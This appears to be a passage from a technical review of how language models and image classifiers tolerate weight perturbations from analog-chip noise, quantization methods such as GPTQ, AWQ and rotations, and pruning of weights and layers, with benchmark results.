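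Normalization layers bring the outputs of the previous layer to a standard spread, so the weights just before such a layer can all shrink by the same factor during training with practically no effect on the network's output. Two networks of the same design can therefore end up with weights of very different sizes and tolerate very different values of σ.

Relative size is a better measure, provided it is calculated separately for each layer. Alkhatib and colleagues also flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer of each classifier. These perturbations had a relative size of less than 2% when measured against all the weights in the network, yet accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points. The first layer holds a very small share of the network's weights, so changes that were very large within that layer were small relative to the whole network.

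Flipping the signs of a fraction p of a layer's weights changes that layer by about 2√p, relative to its original size. ConvNeXt-T lost 82 points when half the signs in its first layer were flipped, a change of about 141% in that layer. ResNet-50 lost about 20 points when 2% of the signs were flipped, a change of about 28% in the layer. Measured over the whole network, however, the two changes are almost the same size, at 1.56% and 1.31%.

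### Noise in analog chips

Some experimental chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and compute weighted sums by adding currents. This saves the energy that ordinary chips use to move weights between memory and processor. But the cells cannot hold exact values, and their conductance drifts over time, so each chip runs a slightly different copy of the network. Chip designers therefore need to know how much noise a trained network tolerates.

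Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested language models on a cluster of 16 such chips. The chips did the models' large matrix multiplications, and ordinary digital hardware did the rest. In their noise model, the error on each weight is proportional to that weight, so σ is the relative size of the noise, and σ = 0.15 means a typical error of 15%. This σ is on a different scale from the one in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which is the same for large and small weights.

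Noise with σ = 0.15 lowered Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K from 0.748 to 0.512. The same noise lowered the score of LLaDA-8B, a model of similar size that generates text differently, from 0.702 to 0.628. Feng and colleagues estimated that Llama-3-8B could tolerate noise of σ = 0.03 before losing 2% of its performance, while LLaDA-8B could tolerate σ = 0.09.

Llama-3-8B generates text from left to right and cannot change a token after writing it. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, starts with a masked answer and fills it in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence and leaving the less certain ones until it has more context. Feng and colleagues argue that this keeps one early mistake from spoiling everything after it.

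They tested this explanation on smaller diffusion models by forcing a token to become final either in the first round or eight rounds later. In a model with 45 million weights, waiting reduced the mismatch in the rest of the text from 0.835 to 0.265. Drawing fresh noise in every round gave no systematic advantage over using the same noise throughout, so the tolerance is not explained by errors averaging out over the rounds.

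Using more rounds per answer also helped. LLaDA-8B lost 40% of its score to the noise with 64 rounds and 4% with 512, but each answer took almost eight times as long. A model with the same altered weights can therefore do much better or worse depending on how it produces its answers. Writing strictly from left to right may cause part of the collapse in ordinary language models.

Llama-3-8B and LLaDA-8B also differ in their training data and the prompts they received, so matched pairs of small models give a cleaner comparison. In the pair with 125 million weights, noise of 0.15 raised the loss by 0.75% in the left-to-right model and by 0.19% in the diffusion model. The diffusion model also did better in the pair with 45 million weights, but by a smaller margin.

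The small left-to-right models tolerated noise of 0.19 and 0.28 before their loss rose by 2%, while Llama-3-8B tolerated only 0.03. Feng and colleagues scored the small models by loss and the large ones by written answers to mathematics problems, which noise degrades much more easily, so this gap is not good evidence against their finding that larger models have wider basins. Of the two small models, which they scored in the same way, the larger tolerated more noise.

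They also simulated stronger noise on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested them on eight benchmarks. Without noise, the two left-to-right models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored higher on average than the two diffusion models. That lead was gone at σ = 0.1, and at σ = 0.3 the diffusion models scored 20 to 45 percentage points higher on every benchmark.

### The largest weight sets the noise

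In other analog designs, the noise depends mainly on the largest weight, because the largest weight in an array of memory cells has to fit within a fixed range of conductances. If one weight is much larger than the rest, the others occupy a small part of the range, so the same physical error is large relative to them.

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated such noise for two kinds of memory. They tested Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B on four multiple-choice benchmarks. With noise in the weights as the only source of error, Phi-3-mini's average score fell from 82.3% to 76.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B's fell from 49.4% to 38.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first model lost about a tenth of its advantage over guessing and the second almost half. These figures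 are for noise 10% above the nominal level, which they chose to match earlier published results. At the nominal level, the scores were 77.9% and 40.7%.

Karfakis and Gupta also translated the noise into an equivalent number of bits. Rounding weights between −w and w to b bits leaves gaps of 2w/2^b between the allowed values, and the typical rounding error is that gap divided by √12. If noise in the weights has the same typical size σ, then

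b = log₂(2w / (√12 σ))

For ViT-B/16, an image classifier, the noise one day after writing the weights was equivalent to rounding them to about 4 bits. According to the formula, that is a typical error of 3.6% of the largest weight. If the largest weight in an array is ten times the typical one, the error is 36% of the typical weight.

Karfakis and Gupta reduced this figure without retraining the network or improving the memory. They multiplied the weights by a rotation matrix, which mixes them so that none stands out, and reversed the rotation digitally during the computation, so the network still computes the same function apart from the noise. In Qwen3-1.7B, rotation lowered the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight by a factor of 2.9. In the example above, that would cut the relative size of the noise from 36% to about 12%.

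The method greatly improved the performance of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, on simulated chips with errors both in the stored weights and in the conversion of signals. These errors reduced Phi-4's average score from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to guessing. With rotation and a related correction to the inputs, it scored 72.2% on the same simulated hardware. Some of the improvement came from smaller conversion errors, so the experiment does not isolate tolerance to noise in the weights. Still, the two versions of Phi-4 compute the same function when there is no noise, so the difference in their scores comes from how the hardware errors affect them.

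## Rounding the weights: quantization

Most openly released language models store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization cuts this to 8, 4 or fewer, which saves memory and usually makes the model faster. With b bits, a weight can take at most 2^b values, so quantization rounds each weight to a nearby allowed value. This rounding perturbs the weights by an amount that is easy to calculate.

### The size of the rounding error

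Suppose the allowed values are evenly spaced, a distance q apart. Rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by at most q/2. If a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two allowed values, the rounding error is uniformly distributed from −q/2 to q/2. Its mean square is q²/12, and its standard deviation is q/√12, or about 0.29q. Treating the error as uniform works well when q is small compared with the spread of the weights, and *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses the same approximation.

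In the simplest scheme, the allowed values are the whole multiples of q from −w to w, where w is the largest absolute weight in the group that shares the grid. With b bits there are 2^(b−1) − 1 steps on each side of zero. The table shows the result for a group whose largest weight is 0.08. It also shows the coding scores that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B under random noise of similar size. Without noise, the model scored 0.88.

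| Bits | Steps on each side | Step q | Typical error | Coding score under similar noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.89 at σ = 0.001 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.0114 | 0.0033 | 0.80 at σ = 0.003 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0267 | 0.0077 | 0 at σ = 0.006 |

The group is only an illustration, since real groups differ in their largest weight and the error grows in proportion to it. Still, the comparison suggests that rounding to 8 bits should do no harm, 4 bits should be near the limit of what the model tolerates, and 3 bits should ruin it.

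Rounding errors depend on the weights, so they might not act like random noise. Khan and T (2026) compared the two in *One Model, Two Precisions*, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model. At 16 bits, the model answered 49.6% of 8,398 multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered the score to 36.8%. Gaussian noise with the same typical error in each weight matrix lowered it to 38.4%, averaged over three draws. When they matched the noise to the rounding error within each small group of weights, the score averaged 30.6% over two draws. With so few draws, the differences could be chance, but plain rounding did roughly as much damage as random noise of the same size.

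### Why good methods beat plain rounding

Part of the improvement comes from making the steps smaller without storing each weight in more bits. If one weight of 0.8 shares a 4-bit grid with the group in the example, the step grows to 0.114 and every weight smaller than 0.057 in magnitude rounds to zero. Engineers therefore give each group of, say, 128 neighbouring weights its own scale, so that a large weight enlarges the steps only in its own group. Khan and T count 32 extra bits per group for a scale and an offset, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight with groups of 128 and a full bit with groups of 32.

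The offset shifts the grid to match weights that are not centred on zero. If a group's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centred on zero has to extend to −1.2, even though no weight is below −0.8. Helcig and colleagues calculate that this makes the step 20% larger and the average squared error 44% larger.

Chip makers have built number formats in which small groups of weights share a scale. *QATFactory* (2026) describes two 4-bit formats of this kind. NVFP4 uses one scale for every 16 weights, while MXFP4 uses one for every 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 98.0% of its average score on four benchmarks after plain rounding of its weights to NVFP4, and 95.6% with MXFP4.

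#### GPTQ: later weights absorb earlier errors

In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) tried to keep each layer's output, rather than its weights, close to the original. For a layer with weights W and typical inputs X, they look for rounded weights Ŵ that make the squared difference between WX and ŴX small. The inputs come from a calibration set of 128 random passages of web text.

The method rounds one column of weights at a time. After each column it adjusts all the weights it has not yet rounded, so that they cancel as much of the new error as possible. For a rounding error e in weight i, the adjustment to the remaining weights is

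δ = −e × (column i of H⁻¹) / (entry i,i of H⁻¹)

where e is the original value minus the rounded one, and H = 2XXᵀ is the Hessian of the layer's output error. It records which inputs tend to be large together, and therefore which weights can stand in for one another.

Suppose two weights, 0.034 and 0.033, always receive equal inputs, and the rounding step is 0.01. Plain rounding turns both into 0.03, so their sum falls from 0.067 to 0.06. GPTQ also rounds the first to 0.03, but then adds the missing 0.004 to the second, which becomes 0.037 and rounds to 0.04. The sum is now 0.07, so the output error is 0.003 instead of 0.007. But the weights have moved further from their original values, with a perturbation of length 0.0081 instead of 0.005.

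The same holds for whole models. Plain rounding moves each weight as little as the grid allows, so GPTQ can't produce a shorter perturbation on the same grid. Frantar and colleagues compared the two methods on identical grids for OPT-175B, an older Meta model with a perplexity of 8.34 before rounding. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised the perplexity to 10.54 and GPTQ raised it to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised it to about 7,300 and GPTQ to 8.68. GPTQ's perturbation was at least as long as the one that destroyed the model, but it did almost no harm because it lay in directions that hardly affect the output.

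Smaller groups lowered perplexity further. When GPTQ quantized OPT-175B to 2 bits, its perplexity was 9.58 with groups of 128 and 8.94 with groups of 32.

#### AWQ: precision where the inputs are large

A layer multiplies each weight by an input, so the same rounding error does more damage where the input is large. In *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), rounding all of OPT-6.7B's weights to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of input channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits brought it down to 11.39. (A channel is the set of weights that multiply one input.) Keeping the 1% with the largest weights instead hardly helped, giving 22.37, and keeping a random 1% gave 24.23.

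Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the weights of an important channel by a factor s and divides the matching input by s. Without rounding, this leaves the network's function unchanged, like the rescaling of ReLU layers. The rounding error in the enlarged weights stays about the same size, but the smaller input reduces its effect by a factor of s. Doubling the weights in 1% of OPT-6.7B's channels lowered the perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Quadrupling them lowered it only to 12.36, because the enlarged weights more often became the largest in their group and coarsened the grid for the others. AWQ searches for the best compromise in each layer and reached 11.39 without any 16-bit channels.

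#### Rotations

Rotation, which Karfakis and Gupta used to even out the weights on simulated analog chips, also works for rounding. A suitable rotation spreads a single weight of 0.8 evenly over 128 positions, at about 0.07 each.

*QuaRot* (2024) applied random rotations of this type to whole language models. Plain rounding to 6 or 8 bits was then lossless, and at 4 bits the models kept 99% of their accuracy, even with the activations (the numbers passed between layers) also rounded. Activations benefit most from rotation because they contain extreme outliers. When only the weights are rounded and the groups are small, rotation may not help. In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiments, it raised ordinary 4-bit rounding only from 97.7% to 97.8% of the original score and lowered MXFP4 from 95.6% to 93.5%. Small groups already isolate large weights, which a rotation may spread into groups that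 had none.

All these methods leave the trained function as it is and change where the rounding error falls. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Taming Sensitive Weights*, instead made the model less sensitive by briefly fine-tuning it with noise added to its most sensitive weights, which lowered the loss curvature in those directions. Plain 4-bit rounding of LLaMA2-7B then did about as well as GPTQ.

### Accuracy after rounding a finished model

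At 8 bits the loss is negligible. With plain rounding, Khan and T measured a drop from 67.7% to 67.5% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 49.6% to 49.5% for Qwen3-0.6B. Even at 6 bits, neither model lost more than a tenth of a point, although a quantized copy with the same score as the original can answer many individual questions differently.

Larger models lose very little when their weights are rounded to 4 bits. Helcig and colleagues rounded every layer to 4 bits with GPTQ, then averaged the share of its original score that each model kept on seven measures of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Qwen3-8B kept 97.6%, Qwen3-32B 99.1% and Llama-3.3-70B 99.8%. The official 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B, which leaves some layers at 16 bits, kept 99.9%.

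They then gave sensitive layers more bits than others and searched for the lowest average number of bits per weight that kept 99% of the original scores. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B needed 3.59 bits, Qwen3-8B needed 4.72, and Qwen3.5-27B needed 3.30 in the layers they rounded. Keeping an overlap of about 99% with the original next-token probabilities took 5 to 6.6 bits. Benchmark scores therefore hold steady well after the model's behaviour has begun to change. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded also depends on how it was trained, including the learning rate.

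Long reasoning is harder to preserve. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) still recommended 4-bit weights as lossless for models that reason at length, with a suitable method, but found larger losses on harder tasks. Lian, Krichene and colleagues tested this in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, and on three general benchmarks.

| Model | Bits and method | AIME 2025 problems solved | General average |
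|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 23 | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, plain rounding | 15 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, GPTQ | 22 | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, AWQ | 24 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3, GPTQ | 19 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3, AWQ | 6 | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 26 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3, GPTQ | 25 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3, AWQ | 22 | 68.7% |

A difference of one or two problems means little, but a fall from 23 to 6 is a clear loss, and it barely shows in the general benchmark scores. The damaged copies also wrote more. With 3-bit AWQ, Qwen3-4B used almost four times as many reasoning tokens as the original. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that, across 28 combinations of model and method, the copies that lost the most accuracy tended to reason the longest.

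At 2 bits, the grid in the worked example has only three values: −0.08, 0 and 0.08. Every weight smaller than 0.04 in magnitude is rounded to zero. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion weights scored zero on five mathematics and programming benchmarks after plain rounding to 1.9 or 2.8 bits. GPTQ does not prevent this loss either, at least in ordinary use at this size.

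Models quantized to 2 bits may keep some of the ability they appear to lose. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, found that 2-bit models often got stuck repeating themselves or reached the length limit before answering. Detecting these loops and intervening raised Qwen3-8B's score from 17.2% to 74.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. But the intervention uses 16-bit computation at selected points, so the higher score can't be attributed to the 2-bit weights alone.

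### Training with the rounding in place

All the copies so far came from rounding a finished model. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the model can adapt. The training program keeps a precise version of every weight but rounds it each time the network computes an output, so the loss reflects the rounded network's errors. The program then updates the precise version, where small changes add up until the weight rounds to the next allowed value.

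Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a variant called OnQ in *Right On Q*. The rounded model writes its own answers, and the original model supplies the target probabilities for each next token, even after the rounded model makes a mistake. On Qwen3-8B, they compared OnQ with GPTQ and AutoRound, another method that rounds after training. The AIME column covers three years of the competition.

| Bits | Method | GSM8K | AIME | Average of nine benchmarks |
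|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | 95.7% | 71.9% | 81.8% |
| 3 | GPTQ | 94.9% | 57.4% | 76.4% |
| 3 | OnQ | 95.2% | 67.0% | 79.2% |
| 2 | GPTQ | 1.3% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 2 | AutoRound | 60.9% | 0% | 33.9% |
| 2 | OnQ | 93.5% | 44.1% | 70.7% |

Some of the runs without training had a lower limit on answer length. The limit may have reduced their AIME scores, but it can't explain a score of 1.3% on GSM8K. Training recovers most of the loss at 2 bits, though much less of it on AIME than on GSM8K.

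Model size also affects how much ability is lost. GPTQ at 3 bits lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 79.9% to 72.7%, but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's from 67.6% to 16.1%. OnQ brought the smaller model back to 60.8%. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports that a trained version of Qwen3-1.7B with 2.42 bits per weight scored 73.0% on MATH-500, down from 91.2%, and 12.3% on AIME, down from 41.4%.

Training finds a different set of weights that works on the coarse grid, so these results show how little precision the skill needs. They do not show that the original Qwen3-8B tolerates a 2-bit perturbation. GPTQ's score of 2.9% is better evidence on that question.

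Several developers now release models whose main version is at 4 bits. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists three such models that use a mixture of experts, in which a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stores its routed experts as 4-bit integers after quantization-aware training. Both keep the router, the attention weights, the table that turns tokens into numbers and the output layer at higher precision. DeepSeek's 4-bit release uses 4 bits for the routed experts and 8 bits for most of the rest.

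A template with 4-bit weights has to be altered differently, because adding noise and then rounding the weights back to the same grid erases every change smaller than half a step. A copy in the same format differs from the template only if some weights move by at least a whole step.

### Making many copies by varying the rounding

Stochastic rounding can produce different copies of the same network, whereas plain rounding always gives the same result. It rounds each weight at random to one of the two neighbouring allowed values, with the nearer one more likely. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 has a 60% chance of becoming 0.03 and a 40% chance of becoming 0.04, so its average stays at 0.034. Each weight that lies between two allowed values is rounded independently, so the number of possible copies is practically unlimited.

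*QuIP* (2023) gives the average squared error of random rounding as q²/6, twice that of nearest rounding, so the typical error is about 41% larger. In the group with a largest weight of 0.08, random rounding raises the typical error from 0.0033 to 0.0047 at 4 bits. At 5 bits, the typical error with random rounding is 0.0022, which suggests that one extra bit more than offsets the increase.

Nam and Lee (2024), in *Ex Uno Pluria*, used stochastic rounding to make varied copies of one network and then averaged their predictions. They measured diversity as the gap between the copies' average loss and the loss of their combined prediction, which is zero if all copies predict the same. For an image classifier with about 300 million weights and a loss of 0.488, they found:

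| Bits | Average loss of a copy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.492 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.507 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.643 | 0.129 |

Copies made with Gaussian noise instead, fitted to the shape of the loss around the weights, had a loss of 0.498 and a diversity of 0.015, both between the values for the 6-bit and 5-bit copies. Random rounding and Gaussian noise thus seem to raise the loss by similar amounts for the same diversity, and this increase grows steeply below 5 bits.

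Nam and Lee also made 20 copies of Llama-3 8B at 5 bits and tested them on MMLU. The copies kept nearly all their skill, with the average loss rising only from 1.03 to 1.07. Averaging the copies made the model less overconfident and lowered the loss to 0.92, but left the error rate almost unchanged, at 36.4% compared with 36.1% for the original. At a given number of bits, larger image classifiers lost less accuracy but also produced less varied copies, so a large model may need coarser rounding to get the same variety.

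Rotations are another source of variation, because every rotated version of a network computes the same function before rounding but rounds differently. *SpinQuant* (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst. With the more regular rotations that *QuaRot* uses, the gap was still 6 points. Anyone making copies this way would have to test each one and discard the weak ones, though rounding only the weights would probably narrow the gap.

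GPTQ could also produce varied copies of a network. Frantar and colleagues found that the order in which it rounds the weights makes little difference to the quality of the result, especially in large layers. A different order passes the errors to different weights, so shuffling it should give distinct copies that all benefit from the way GPTQ steers errors. Stochastic rounding alone lacks that benefit because it scatters the error in every direction.

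## Removing weights and layers: pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Deleting a weight w is the same as adding −w to it, so the perturbation is as long as the vector of deleted weights.

For a given number of deletions, removing the smallest weights gives the shortest perturbation. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the relative sizes are:

| Share of weights deleted | Relative size, smallest first | Relative size, random choice |
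|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 12% | 55% |
| 50% | 27% | 71% |
| 70% | 47% | 84% |

Deleting the smallest half of a network's weights removes only 7% of the total squared length, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

### Choosing which weights to delete

Magnitude pruning, the oldest and simplest rule, deletes the weights closest to zero. It minimizes the length of the perturbation but ignores its direction.

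The quadratic approximation suggests a better score, ½hw², which is roughly how much the loss rises when a weight w whose own curvature is h is deleted. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.125, so the larger weight should be removed first. LeCun and colleagues built a pruning method on such second-order information in 1989 and named it Optimal Brain Damage, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. The score treats each weight separately, but a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also accounts for how the weights interact.

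Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the successor's approach fast enough for language models with over 100 billion weights. Like GPTQ, their method works column by column and uses calibration text to adjust the weights it has not yet reached, except that the error e in the formula is now the whole deleted weight. The score for deleting weight i is

w² / (entry i,i of H⁻¹)

where H = XXᵀ is half of GPTQ's Hessian. The score is the squared output error that remains after the best possible adjustment.

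Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, then deletes the weights with the lowest products and leaves the others unchanged. Input size matters because in large language models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. If a layer's inputs were uncorrelated, the square of Wanda's score would equal SparseGPT's score.

Suppose a hidden unit has three weights:

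| Weight | Typical input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.1, which changes the unit's weighted sum by about 2. Wanda deletes the weight of 0.5, which changes the sum by about 0.5. Wanda therefore changes the weights five times as much but the sum only a quarter as much. If the first input is always half the second, SparseGPT can cancel this change in the sum by raising the second weight from 0.3 to 0.55.

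Input size explains most of the difference between magnitude pruning and Wanda. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, magnitude pruning raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29, while Wanda raised it to 7.26. Magnitude pruning raised it to only 8.86 when it compared weights that multiply the same input, because it stopped deleting too many of the weights that multiply large inputs.

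### Tolerance without retraining: the 2023 results

Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and ruined the model beyond 30%. Using a different method, Frantar and Alistarh removed 50 to 60% of the same model's weights with little loss in accuracy. They also found that larger models tolerated a given sparsity better than smaller ones.

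Sun and colleagues measured average accuracy on seven tests, with no examples in the prompt and no retraining:

| Model | Original | Half deleted, magnitude | Half deleted, SparseGPT | Half deleted, Wanda | 2:4 pattern, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 64.1% |

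The last column also shows the results of deleting half the weights, but in a pattern that some Nvidia chips can exploit, with two zeros in every four consecutive weights. This 2:4 pattern requires a method to delete two weights from each group even where all four matter, whereas an unrestricted method could keep all four and delete all of the next group instead. For LLaMA-7B, the pattern increased the loss of accuracy from 5.8 to 11.5 points, but the model ran 1.24 times as fast.

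LLaMA-7B could lose little more than half its weights before it stopped being useful. Removing 70% of them with the pruning method Wanda raised its perplexity to 84.5. Adjusting the remaining weights lowered this to 29.7, which was still too high for the model to be useful. The same adjustment had made no difference at 50% sparsity.

### Reasoning and code in newer models

The 2023 tests mostly involved choosing among given answers. Newer models write long chains of reasoning, which pruning damages more easily.

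Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, traced part of the damage to the calibration text. SparseGPT normally uses ordinary web pages, but a reasoning model spends most of its time processing its own reasoning. They therefore calibrated it on mathematics problems together with the reasoning that the unpruned model wrote for them. The table shows scores without retraining for three Qwen3 models:

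| Model | Weights deleted | MATH-500, web text | MATH-500, own reasoning | AIME 2025, web text | AIME 2025, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 90.6% | 90.6% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 34.6% | 85.8% | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 96.2% | 96.2% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 94.8% | 97.2% | 18 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 90.6% | 96.8% | 16 | 19 |
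| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 56.4% | 86.2% | 1 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 97.2% | 97.2% | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 9 | 18 |

With suitable calibration text, the 8B and 14B models showed no measurable loss at 40% sparsity. At 50%, switching to ALPS, a more accurate pruning algorithm, raised Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 86.2% to 94.0% with the same kind of calibration text. The sparsity a model can tolerate therefore depends on the pruning method.

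Pruning reduced programming scores more than math scores. A 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model scored 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With half its weights deleted, it scored 9.9% after calibration on web text and 28.3% after calibration on its own reasoning. On MATH-500, the version calibrated on its own reasoning scored 90.0%, down from 93.6% before pruning.

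Deleting half the weights also saves no more memory than rounding them from 16 bits to 8, which costs almost nothing in accuracy.

Pruned reasoning models lose some of their score by failing to finish answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several reasoning models with SparseGPT and calibration text from *OBC-Prune* (2026), a method that keeps a pruned model's answers close to their original length. They looked at the harder MATH-500 problems that the unpruned models had solved. When sparsity in the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model rose from 50% to 60%, the share of answers that hit the limit of 16,384 tokens rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. The share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

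At 60% sparsity, about 41% of the model's unfinished answers already contained the right solution, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then kept rechecking it and repeating itself. Quadrupling the token limit barely changed accuracy on AIME, so the limit alone did not explain the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the pruned models correct solutions written by the unpruned model. At the point where the unpruned model had stopped reasoning, the 7-billion-weight model assigned the stop marker a probability above 0.92 at 50% and 60% sparsity, but about 0.04 at 70%. Moderate pruning therefore left the model able to identify a good stopping point, but less able to reach one when writing its own solutions.

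Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state at every token made it more likely to stop. For the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model at 50% sparsity, this raised the average score on mathematics and code from 60.2% to 63.9%, compared with 71.9% before pruning. At 60% sparsity, the score rose from 44.0% to 47.1%. Failure to stop therefore accounts for part of the damage, but this correction recovered less than a third of the loss at 50% sparsity and about a ninth at 60%.

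### Removing whole layers

A transformer layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. If the layer is removed, its input goes unchanged to the next layer, just as it would if all the layer's weights were set to zero. Removing a quarter of the layers is therefore a perturbation with a relative size of about 50%, if all layers have weight vectors of similar length.

Engineers choose which layers to remove in several ways. *ShortGPT*, by Men and colleagues, introduced a score called Block Influence, which compares the vector of numbers entering each layer with the one leaving it. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the layer has changed little and is a candidate for removal. A cruder method removes layers from the end of the network. A greedy search removes the layer whose absence lowers a benchmark score the least, then repeats the test on the smaller network.

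In *PIP*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for layers that contribute little to telling similar sentences apart. They made small spelling edits that changed a text's meaning, such as "later" to "alter", and removed the layers whose gradients differed least between the two versions. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 20% of their parameters removed kept over 85% of their accuracy on average, across tests that were mostly multiple-choice.

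Several other teams got similar results, removing 20 to 25% of layers and keeping over 80% of the original accuracy on such tests, according to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). These teams include Men and colleagues, and Gromov and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, 2024).

Removing a quarter of their layers nearly eliminated two models' ability to solve written math problems. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 89.4% to 2.1% when 7 of its 28 layers were removed, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 79.3% to 0.9% when 8 of its 32 were removed. Removing even one layer can cause a large drop, and the critical layers differ between models.

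Shrestha and colleagues then retrained the reduced models on answers written by the original ones. The table shows what share of its original scores Qwen2.5-7B kept when they chose the layers by greedy search:

| Layers removed | GSM8K | Programming (HumanEval+) | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 82% | 93% |
| 3 | 90% | 63% | 91% |
| 5 | 82% | 66% | 85% |
| 7 | 59% | 35% | 80% |

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate how much ability remains, because guessing earns points. The retrained Qwen model, missing 7 layers chosen by Block Influence, kept about 80% of its original accuracy on seven such tests but 47% on tasks that required written answers. Guessing alone would average about 32% on the seven tests. The model's average fell from about 68% to 55%, so it kept only about 63% of its lead over guessing. Guessing therefore accounts for roughly half of the apparent gap between the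 two kinds of task.

Errors building up over long answers do not fully explain the remaining gap. The same model's accuracy on simple sums with single-digit answers fell from 96% to 37% and recovered to 74% after retraining. Its accuracy at closing brackets in short pieces of code fell from 85% to 40%, and retraining raised it only to 49.5%.

Engineers can also make a model narrower by shortening the list of numbers that passes between layers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B's average score on seven tests fell from 60.6% to 58.5% with 10% removed and to 54.9% with 20% removed. Its score on MMLU alone fell from 60.5% to 49.6% with 20% removed. Individual weights are easier to remove in large numbers because a pruning method can choose each one separately.

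### Why retraining recovers much of the loss

Training adjusted the remaining weights to work together with the deleted ones. After pruning, the remaining weights are no longer at their best values, and moving them in any of many directions would lower the loss. Retraining moves them in these directions. SparseGPT's adjustment does something similar within each layer, while retraining can use every remaining weight in the network to reduce the final error.

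Sun and colleagues retrained LLaMA-7B on web text after Wanda had deleted half its weights, and kept the deleted weights at zero:

| Retraining | Perplexity, free choice | Accuracy, free choice | Perplexity, 2:4 pattern | Accuracy, 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.26 | 54.2% | 11.53 | 48.5% |
| Small add-on weights, 12 hours on one chip | 6.84 | 56.5% | 8.24 | 54.5% |
| All weights, 3 days on four chips | 5.98 | 58.2% | 7.02 | 56.2% |

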